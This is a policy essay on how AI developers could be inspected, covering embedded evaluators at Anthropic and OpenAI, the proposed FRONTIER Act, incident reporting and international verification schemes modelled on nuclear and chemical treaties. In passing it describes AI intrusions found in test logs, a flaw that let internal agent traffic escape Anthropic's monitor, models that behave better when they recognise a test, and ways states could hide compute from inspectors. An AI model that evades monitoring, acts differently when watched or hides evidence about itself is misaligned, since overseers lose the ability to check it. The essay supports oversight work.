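A nuclear inspector can compare the plant with a safety analysis that the regulator has already reviewed. Unless the government set standards first, an AI inspector would have no such baseline and could check only whether the company was following its own safety framework.

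The logs are probably the most important item. At Dugway, inspectors read the written procedures but didn't review how the laboratory made its samples, and the laboratory shipped live anthrax for years. An AI inspector who read only a company's policies could also miss unsafe practices.

But the logs are enormous. Anthropic had to search 141,006 runs to find its three intrusions, and those runs came only from tests. Inspectors would have to read most of the records with AI, possibly a model made by the company under inspection. That model might make mistakes or, in the worst case, hide evidence about itself, so inspectors would also need to check samples by hand and use a rival company's model.

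### Evaluators by invitation

In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify traffic from internal agents, so that traffic was much less likely to be monitored. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

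METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

In September, Amodei promised evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. They would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September.

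Anthropic has gone further. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the METR team company equipment and desks in its offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. The company has held early discussions with Hugging Face too.

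OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried this, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise. OpenAI offers "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, selected for each project, which is less than an employee would have. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

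Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The restriction keeps gossip out of published findings, but an employee's warning might never reach the public if no document supported it.

Even so, invited inspections have led to improvements. After an earlier exercise at OpenAI, METR reported in October that the company had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

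### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research is the best example so far of what access can achieve. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use.

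METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

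METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI's contribution. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Access also let METR compare what Anthropic published with what it wrote privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but said it was less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private report. The public statement sounded more certain than the private one, though it wasn't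 false.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The filing cited what the company expected from future models, so it isn't clear whether METR's work influenced the decision.

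Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, but METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic doesn't seem to have used its power to suppress criticism, since in May METR (2026) published a review that found an earlier risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

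The redactions still matter because METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on points where another expert might disagree.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would require each of the largest developers to hire a private organisation for continuing assessment, including of risks from internal use. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license these organisations as verifiers.

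The verifier would have a right to access unredacted records, computer systems and staff. At least every six months, it would send a report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it before officials saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it would fix any problems, and the verifier would have a week to say whether the proposed fixes were good enough. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

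Refusing access could cost a company up to $1 million a day. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, a year of refusal would cost about 1.8% of revenue, which is noticeable but affordable. The penalty for defying an emergency order from the Secretary would be ten times as high, and anyone who wilfully defied one could go to prison for up to ten years.

The standard verifiers would apply is a weak point. Under it, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. There is no agreed way to calculate this, and an optimistic company could justify almost any level of risk. Amodei, for example, believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A verifier who accepted that forecast might tolerate a very large risk.

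### Government examiners

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would rather have the government inspect AI companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that federal teams test the models and that a standing group of examiners check each company's safety practices. The examiners' role is based on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. Private verifiers could help later, once the government was satisfied that enough good ones existed, but officials would always carry out some examinations themselves.

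ARI says private verifiers could check that a company follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough. This division is sensible because how much risk the public should accept is a political question. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the unsigned proposal from November 2026, also relies on federal examiners, who would work inside the companies and check them against safeguards set by the government.

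The proposals disagree about liability. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small organisation might be unwilling to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage. ARI would allow limited protection while the government examined the same risks, but thinks a market of verifiers who can't be sued for their own negligence would be about the worst possible outcome.

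Under the bill, a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had assessed turned out to lack adequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable fix. This would discourage verifiers from approving everything, though it might also lead them to list every conceivable weakness to protect themselves.

Government examiners don't always prevent failures either. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023 but didn't force the bank to fix them in time.

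### Would a statute have changed METR's assessment?

The public might not have seen much more of METR's evidence under the FRONTIER Act. Companies could still redact trade secrets from public reports, and a method that would help competitors is likely to qualify as one. But the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could read everything and challenge redactions they thought were too broad. Anthropic would also have had to justify each type of redaction.

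The bill might not have covered METR's main question, though. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and models that evade control, but not faster AI research, which could make all of those dangers arrive sooner. A verifier could look at the subject as background, but a developer might object that it fell outside the assessment.

Under ARI's plan, developers would report to the government every quarter on how far they had automated their research, and within four business days of any major change. They would have to disclose measures such as the share of computing used for autonomous work and the share of that work's output that people had checked. Officials could then follow the trend at several companies, instead of relying on one company's willingness to admit outsiders for eleven weeks.

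A statute would also put competitors on an equal footing. Charnock and colleagues note that a court can compel disclosure of what outside reviewers find. For example, a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A company that volunteers for inspection therefore takes a legal risk that a more secretive rival avoids.

### Who would pay, and who would do the work?

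METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Forgoing payment protects METR's independence but is hard to extend to a whole industry. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which would give verifiers a reason to please the developers they assess. ARI proposes routing fees through a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of a verifier's income could come from one company.

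An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports ARI's approach. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to industrial plants, paid them from a central fund, and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully than auditors whom plants chose and paid. The plants with assigned auditors responded by polluting less. Assessing an AI company is harder than measuring smoke, but an auditor whom the company chose and paid would have the same conflict of interest.

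Finding enough examiners may be harder than paying them. Placing six examiners at each of five companies would take 30 people. If each cost $500,000 a year, which is plausible given what AI companies pay, the total would be $15 million, the entire budget of CAISI, the government's testing centre. The companies could easily cover this through fees, but they would also be trying to hire the same people.

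Examiners who hope for a job at the company they inspect may go easy on it. American law makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI examiners could also cover jobs at the company's competitors, to protect its secrets. A year is probably long enough for most technical secrets to go out of date, but the restriction would make it even harder to recruit examiners.

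Regular rotation also helps prevent capture, and ARI would require it. But new inspectors need time to learn how a company's systems work. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring only because its employee knew the infrastructure well. Replacing one or two members of a team at a time would be better than replacing everyone at once.

### Keeping secrets

Companies reasonably worry that inspectors will leak valuable information. But an inspector on site can pose less risk than a remote one, because the company doesn't have to send anything over the internet. European Central Bank inspectors, for instance, work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting and can read its systems without changing them. Charnock and colleagues add that an evaluator bound by a strict waiting period before joining a rival could pose less risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join one immediately.

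Evaluators are also targets for hackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its AI accounts in March and tried to reach internal data in May through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both attacks as near misses. The more companies an evaluator inspects, the more attractive it becomes to hackers, which is a good reason to keep the most sensitive material on the companies' own computers.

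Some examiners would need security clearances. Anyone checking whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon may have to handle Restricted Data, and the government's tests of cyber capabilities are classified. Clearances can take months to get, and many foreign researchers are ineligible. A few cleared members could do this work while the rest of the team examined logs and procedures.

### Models that notice a test

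Some models can recognise tests and may behave better during them. Embedded evaluators can partly reduce this problem by reading records of ordinary work, when the model has no particular reason to think it is being tested. Apollo's project at OpenAI will look at both tests and ordinary work. If a model behaved well in tests but tried to avoid monitoring in its daily work, the difference would be important evidence.

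Evaluators can also examine versions of a model from earlier in training, before it learned to hide bad behavior. None of this is certain to work, because a capable model might always act as if someone is watching.

### Learning from near misses

Incident reports are much cheaper than permanent inspectors, and they can prompt other companies to find incidents of their own. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic discovered its three intrusions only when it searched its records after OpenAI's disclosure. Google and Meta later turned out to have had similar incidents. If OpenAI had promptly told other developers about its RubyGems incident in May, they might have checked their test environments two months sooner.

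The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. This is much broader than California's rule and would probably cover the Hugging Face intrusion, though the bill doesn't define "loss of control". Members of the public, including victims, could also report incidents. But the bill only requires officials to send Congress an anonymised annual summary, which is too slow to warn other companies.

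The bill also does little to protect companies that report honestly. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports, and nothing in the bill prevents them from using a report against the company that sent it. ARI would promise that no developer faces a penalty for a truthful disclosure alone, and would protect companies that correct their own errors in good faith.

Aviation has a well-tested system for reporting mistakes. American pilots, air traffic controllers and others can report them in confidence to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. NASA runs the system because pilots didn't trust the aviation regulator, which can suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, but accidents and crimes don't qualify. An AI version could protect an engineer who admits to misconfiguring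 a test, without excusing a company that ignored repeated warnings.

### Protecting people who speak up

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. In 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, but the case shows why a company's promise of openness may not be enough.

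California's SB 53 protects employees who report a serious danger, but mainly those whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on general whistleblower law, which mostly covers reports of illegal conduct. That is a problem for frontier AI because much dangerous work is legal. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns.

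The FRONTIER Act has no section on whistleblowers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, the bill is meant to override closely related state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, including SB 53. California's whistleblower protections for employees would probably survive, since the bill doesn't list whistleblowing among those subjects, but a clear statement in the bill preserving them would be safer.

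A legal right to report isn't enough if nobody uses it. Inspectors general receive very few anonymous reports about select agent laboratories, which could mean there is little to report or people are afraid to report it. AI employees may be more willing to come forward, given how many signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter. They would also need to reach somebody who understood the problem and could investigate it. Under ARI's plan, a whistleblower's report could prompt an immediate examination by people who already knew the company's systems.

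## Could an international body check AI development?

An international body could probably check the largest AI training runs, because they need buildings full of specialised chips. Checking small experiments, new training methods or copies of a finished model would be much harder. As of December 2026, no international body has the power to inspect AI developers, so the best evidence comes from oversight of nuclear material, chemical weapons and dangerous pathogens.

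National inspectors can't do this job alone. An American official has no right to enter a Chinese company, and a government that slows down its own developers will want to know whether foreign rivals have slowed down too.

### Counting plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards. By 30 June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, according to the IAEA. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at about 1,300 sites in 2024.

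A state first declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Each plant keeps accounts. The opening stock, plus what arrives and minus what leaves, should equal what the staff find at the next stocktaking. Inspectors compare these accounts with their own measurements. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record what moves.

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is 8 kg for plutonium. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) gives the official definition, roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The agency's basic goal is to detect within a month the loss of that much separated plutonium. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg. If the IAEA did the same, it would need about twice as many inspections, so the choice depends partly on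 money.

A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If its accounts came up 8 kg short, nobody could tell from the numbers alone whether someone had taken the plutonium or the instruments were slightly off.

The plant in this example is close to a real one. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes Japan's Rokkasho plant, where 8 kg would be about 0.1% of the yearly plutonium. He also gives a formula the IAEA once used for the smallest loss that accounting could be expected to reveal:

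E = 3.29 × measurement error × amount handled between stocktakings

The factor of 3.29 gives a 95% chance of catching a real loss and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For our plant, E is 3.29 × 0.01 × 8,000, or about 263 kg, which is 33 significant quantities. Monthly stocktaking would reduce E to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities, and the plant would have to interrupt its work twelve times a year.

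Real plants have had gaps of this size. By 1994, a Japanese fuel plant at Tokaimura couldn't account for about 69 kg of plutonium, apparently because powder had stuck inside the equipment. The operator spent $100 million and more than two years reducing the gap to under 10 kg. At Britain's Thorp plant, liquid containing about 190 kg of plutonium leaked from a pipe before staff confirmed the leak in 2005. The first warning was a discrepancy in the plutonium accounts, which appeared only after about eight months of leaking.

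Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, and instruments may have improved since he wrote. But the example explains why the IAEA supplements accounting with tools such as cameras, which can show that nobody carried anything out of a room even if weighing the material can't.

### What Iraq built next door

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted safeguards, then ran a secret nuclear weapons programme that went undetected for a decade. In *Timeline IRAQ*, Baute (2004) explains that inspectors checked only the materials and installations Iraq declared. Some of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a research centre that also had declared facilities. Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022) describes a whole parallel system for producing nuclear material close to the sites inspectors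 visited.

Inspectors uncovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave them access to any site, document or person. One of their best techniques was to wipe surfaces and analyse the particles collected. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office, so he had a reason to defend its record, but he calls the earlier approach a mistake.

The main reform was the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that states can sign. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) widened safeguards in several ways:

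- A state must describe research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material, provided the government funds, authorises or controls the work.
- For private research on the most sensitive subjects, such as enriching uranium, the state must make "every reasonable effort" to provide the same information.
- The state must share its plans for developing the fuel cycle over the next ten years.
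- Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol is a useful precedent for AI because it requires states to declare research before anyone has produced dangerous material. However, it excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". This exemption does limited harm in nuclear oversight, since a physicist with a new theory of enrichment still needs a plant to use it. A similar exemption would be a bigger problem for AI, where researchers can sometimes test a new idea within hours.

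The protocol is also voluntary. It was in force in 144 states in June 2025, according to the IAEA. Inspectors had reached the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states and were still evaluating 63 others, according to an EU statement to the agency's board.

The agency can't punish anyone, but it reports violations to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Its inspectors can work only if states let them in and conditions are safe enough. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that an Iranian opposition group, not the agency, exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. The agency stopped its verification work in Iran when Israel began attacking the country in June 2025 (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors had returned by November, but the agency's director general said they still needed access to the attacked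 sites.

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI oversight is which countries would have to accept inspections. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, and safeguards there apply only to selected facilities. These two countries also lead in AI, and both can veto Security Council resolutions. An AI body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would therefore be weakest in the countries where most of the inspection would be needed.

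Arms control between rivals may be a better model. Under START I, an American–Soviet treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals, inspectors stayed at certain missile factories around the clock and checked every vehicle large enough to carry a missile out. But such arrangements can end quickly. Russia halted inspections under a later treaty in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months afterwards, citing Western support for Ukraine.

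### Nerve agents by the gram

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans chemical weapons but allows research with the same chemicals. It defines a weapon mainly by its purpose, so the ban can cover a newly invented poison that isn't on any of the treaty's lists.

Schedule 1 chemicals, such as the nerve agent sarin, have few uses except as weapons. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for research, medicine, drug development or protection against chemical attack. One small facility in each country can produce them under international inspection. Other laboratories can make smaller amounts with their government's approval. A country doesn't have to declare a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine.

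These limits are sensible because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent, while a chemist may need only a few grams to test an antidote. A small laboratory could still make enough poison for a murder, but the police would deal with that. An AI treaty could also exempt small experiments, as long as they rarely lead to a dangerous model.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects declared sites and watched its members destroy their declared stockpiles, the last of them in July 2023. Any member can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state at short notice, and that state has no right to refuse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that no state has ever used this right. One likely reason is that a request amounts to a public accusation, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.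 The possibility of an inspection might still deter some cheating.

Syria shows that declared stockpiles are easier to deal with than hidden ones. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but later used chemical weapons again. The OPCW's members eventually suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate or formal verification process. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then broke it for nearly two decades. Its biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

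Defectors revealed the programme's true scale, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential and that the treaty relied too much on what states reported about themselves.

Inspections would not necessarily have settled whether the Soviet Union was developing biological weapons. American and British experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991 and saw much that looked suspicious, but their hosts denied everything. Much of the equipment used to grow biological weapons can also make vaccines. Regular inspections would have made such a large programme harder to hide, but they might have led to years of argument instead of proof.

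Members negotiated for years over an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. One of its objections was that inspectors might expose companies' secrets. AI developers would raise the same objection.

### The last stocks of smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees smallpox research, a much smaller problem. It declared the disease eradicated in 1980, and only two laboratories, the CDC in Atlanta and the Vector centre in Siberia, Russia, may now hold the virus. A WHO committee reviews their proposed research, and WHO teams inspect both sites, normally every two years. WHO rules forbid other laboratories from making the virus or holding more than a fifth of its genetic material.

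This arrangement has lasted for decades despite poor relations between the two governments. It is easy to run because there are only two sites and both governments accept the visits. But the WHO can't fine a laboratory or close it. Vector was once part of the Soviet weapons programme, so a government can hold an approved stock of a virus and secretly do other work with it.

Oversight of two laboratories doesn't reveal what others have, and the forgotten vials that staff found near Washington in 2014 were in neither of them. In 2017, it emerged that Canadian scientists had built horsepox, a related virus, from pieces of DNA they ordered by post, at a cost of about $100,000. Guarding stored samples offers less protection once people can rebuild the virus from published information.

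### What inspectors could see from outside

Advanced chips, which very few companies can make, are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the special memory, and only the Dutch company ASML builds a machine that the factories need. An international body could therefore watch a handful of factories and follow each new chip to its data centre.

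Existing chips are harder to find. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them. It located data centres holding only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten, who work for a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, use this data and think around a million chips could have no traceable owner.

Large data centres are fairly easy to see. The table uses Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as its unit. The last column assumes that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and that the developer gets 40% of that in practice.

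| Chips | Power | What a satellite could see | Time to reach the EU's 10²⁵ threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual for the building's size | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Coolers like those on a hospital or hotel | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | About 8 years |

In one small test, a computer program that searched satellite pictures found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all the smaller ones. Small data centres are also hard to find in electricity records, because millions of businesses use around 0.1 MW. A steady 10 MW load stands out, though it could also be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

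A country that managed to hide 10,000 chips could train a model at the EU's threshold in about a month and one at California's in less than ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site ten times larger would be difficult to hide, but they don't rule it out.

A stricter treaty would be harder to verify. If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, a developer with only 1,000 chips could exceed it within a month, and satellites probably wouldn't detect the chips. As training methods improve, a treaty will need lower limits to cover equally capable models.

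The number of large data centres looks manageable. A 2023 estimate cited by Koopmanschap and Barten put the number above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325. That is probably an undercount, and companies have built many more since, but the upper figure is close to the number of nuclear sites the IAEA visited in 2024.

### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether its chips are being used to train a banned model or for something else, such as answering customers' questions. One approach is to estimate the site's total computing from its electricity use, then compare that with the work the operator declares.

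This has the same problem as the plutonium plant. Under the table's assumptions, 100,000 chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations in a year. A 1% error is 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, enough to hide a training run above the EU's threshold.

Inspectors could also check training records. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. An inspector could pick a few of these copies at random, repeat the next stretch of training with the data the developer declared, and check whether the result matches the next saved copy. A developer would find it hard to fake an entire record that passed these checks. But chips don't always produce the same result twice, so inspectors would have to allow small differences, which a dishonest developer might exploit.

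None of these checks shows whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with nuclear treaties, which rely on physical measurements that trained experts can confirm independently; no comparable instrument exists for AI.

### Ideas and copies

Small experiments would escape almost any inspection. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size in the world.

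A small-quantity exemption like the one for nerve agents would be a problem for AI research, because a better algorithm discovered on eight chips can make every large data centre more productive, whereas a hundred grams of sarin does not grow. However, many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one. Researchers who want to be sure an idea works at scale need far more chips, which makes them easier to notice.

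Copied weights are even harder to control. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 400 gigabytes and fits on a drive the size of a phone. Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the plant, but copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

Scher therefore considers measures that target people as well as machines. The 28 he lists include rewards for whistleblowers, international search warrants, auditors inside companies, AI tools that review code for banned research, lie detectors, and sting operations. Many people would find some of these unacceptable in a free country. Scher estimates that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort devoted to it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative. He works for the Machine Intelligence Research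 Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

Methods that depend on people may also become less effective as AI does more of the research. Defectors exposed the Soviet programme, but a secret project that relied mostly on AI agents would have few employees who could reveal it.

### Proposals for a verification system

Earlier work mostly listed the options. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods in three groups. Governments can use satellites, customs records and other intelligence without anyone's permission. Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI companies need the host's consent. Chips that report their location or use require the manufacturers' cooperation. The paper also describes ways to cheat, such as putting a data centre underground or inside a power station, where its electricity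 use would attract less attention.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, go into much more detail. They propose six largely independent layers of checks:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
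- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Each layer is meant to eventually be able to catch a violation by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The last three could start fairly soon. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more development and testing. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so it doesn't solve the problem of small experiments.

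Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest simpler interim methods. Inspectors could point cameras at the chips and jointly monitor everything that enters or leaves the building, as START inspectors did at missile factories. They think the joint monitoring could be ready in less than two years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as possible now, but warns that it takes a lot of staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

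The most drastic plan is a complete draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. States would move their chips into monitored buildings, where existing AI services could keep running. If inspectors couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

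Switching chips off allows the surest verification, because an inspector can easily confirm that a machine has no power. It would also be extremely expensive for an industry that has spent so much on them, and inspectors would still have to find the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the attention had gone to monitoring known sites, although enforcement is likely to fail first at hidden ones.

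Governments could try some of these methods without a treaty. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends testing them on chips that American companies sell abroad. For example, inspectors could visit the buyer's data centre in person or by video and check whether the declared use makes sense for the buyer's business. This would help enforce export controls and show which methods work, but not whether Americans would accept foreign inspectors at home.

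### Protecting secrets during an inspection

Inspectors with enough access to verify an AI treaty may also be able to steal valuable technology. The risk is greater than at a nuclear plant, because a copy of a model's weights is the finished product, whereas photographs of a reactor aren't enough to build one.

Under the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for "managed access". The state might then cover a control panel or keep inspectors out of part of a room, as long as they can still rule out secret nuclear activity. The AI version could be a sealed computer inside the data centre that examines the records and reports only whether the operator followed the rules. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides would vet such devices before installation.

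That would be hard to do well. Each government would worry that the other had hidden a way to spy in the device, and if the device had too little access to the records, someone could cheat by feeding it false ones. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power. For instance, whoever controlled a remote switch for the world's AI chips could use it for political pressure. They therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of the switch.

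Simple checks, such as counting chips or watching a facility's gate, reveal much less than inspections that require access to code. An agreement that limited the size of data centres would therefore threaten fewer secrets than one that limited what companies do inside them, but it would also restrict a lot of harmless work.

### Would cheating pay?

Even a good inspection system is useless if governments don't want an agreement. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China, contrary to the usual worry that each side would rather race ahead.

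An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose a government gives 6 points to an outcome in which both sides keep an agreement, 3 to one in which both race, and 10 to cheating without the other side noticing. If the other side does notice, it starts racing too. With a chance d of detection, cheating is worth

10 × (1 − d) + 3 × d = 10 − 7d

This is less than 6 if d is above 4/7 (about 57%). Imperfect verification can therefore be enough to make cheating a bad bet.

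But the required chance of detection rises with the value of a secret lead. If the lead is worth 30 points instead of 10, the chance of detection has to exceed 89%. A government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting military dominance will demand near-perfect verification, while one that fears losing control of its own models will value a secret lead much less, because the disaster could happen at home.

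Inspectors also have to detect cheating early. If the cheating side already has a much stronger model by the time inspectors notice, the other side may not be able to catch up.

In a second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The argument seems right for very large training runs at known sites, but it is much less convincing for algorithms and hidden data centres.

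### Washington and Beijing

Chinese leaders have often called for international cooperation on AI. In 2023, China and other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which described many AI risks as "inherently international in nature". In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and his government published an action plan that called for shared safety standards. Neither proposal offered foreign inspectors access to Chinese data centres.

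Safety also competes with other goals in China. Baker and colleagues report that the government retreated from stricter AI safety proposals during a debate in which some argued that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". American politicians who oppose regulation make a similar argument about falling behind China.

In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. A month earlier, the UN General Assembly had created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, but neither can carry out inspections. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that international legal work is now urgent because of AI companies' own warnings.

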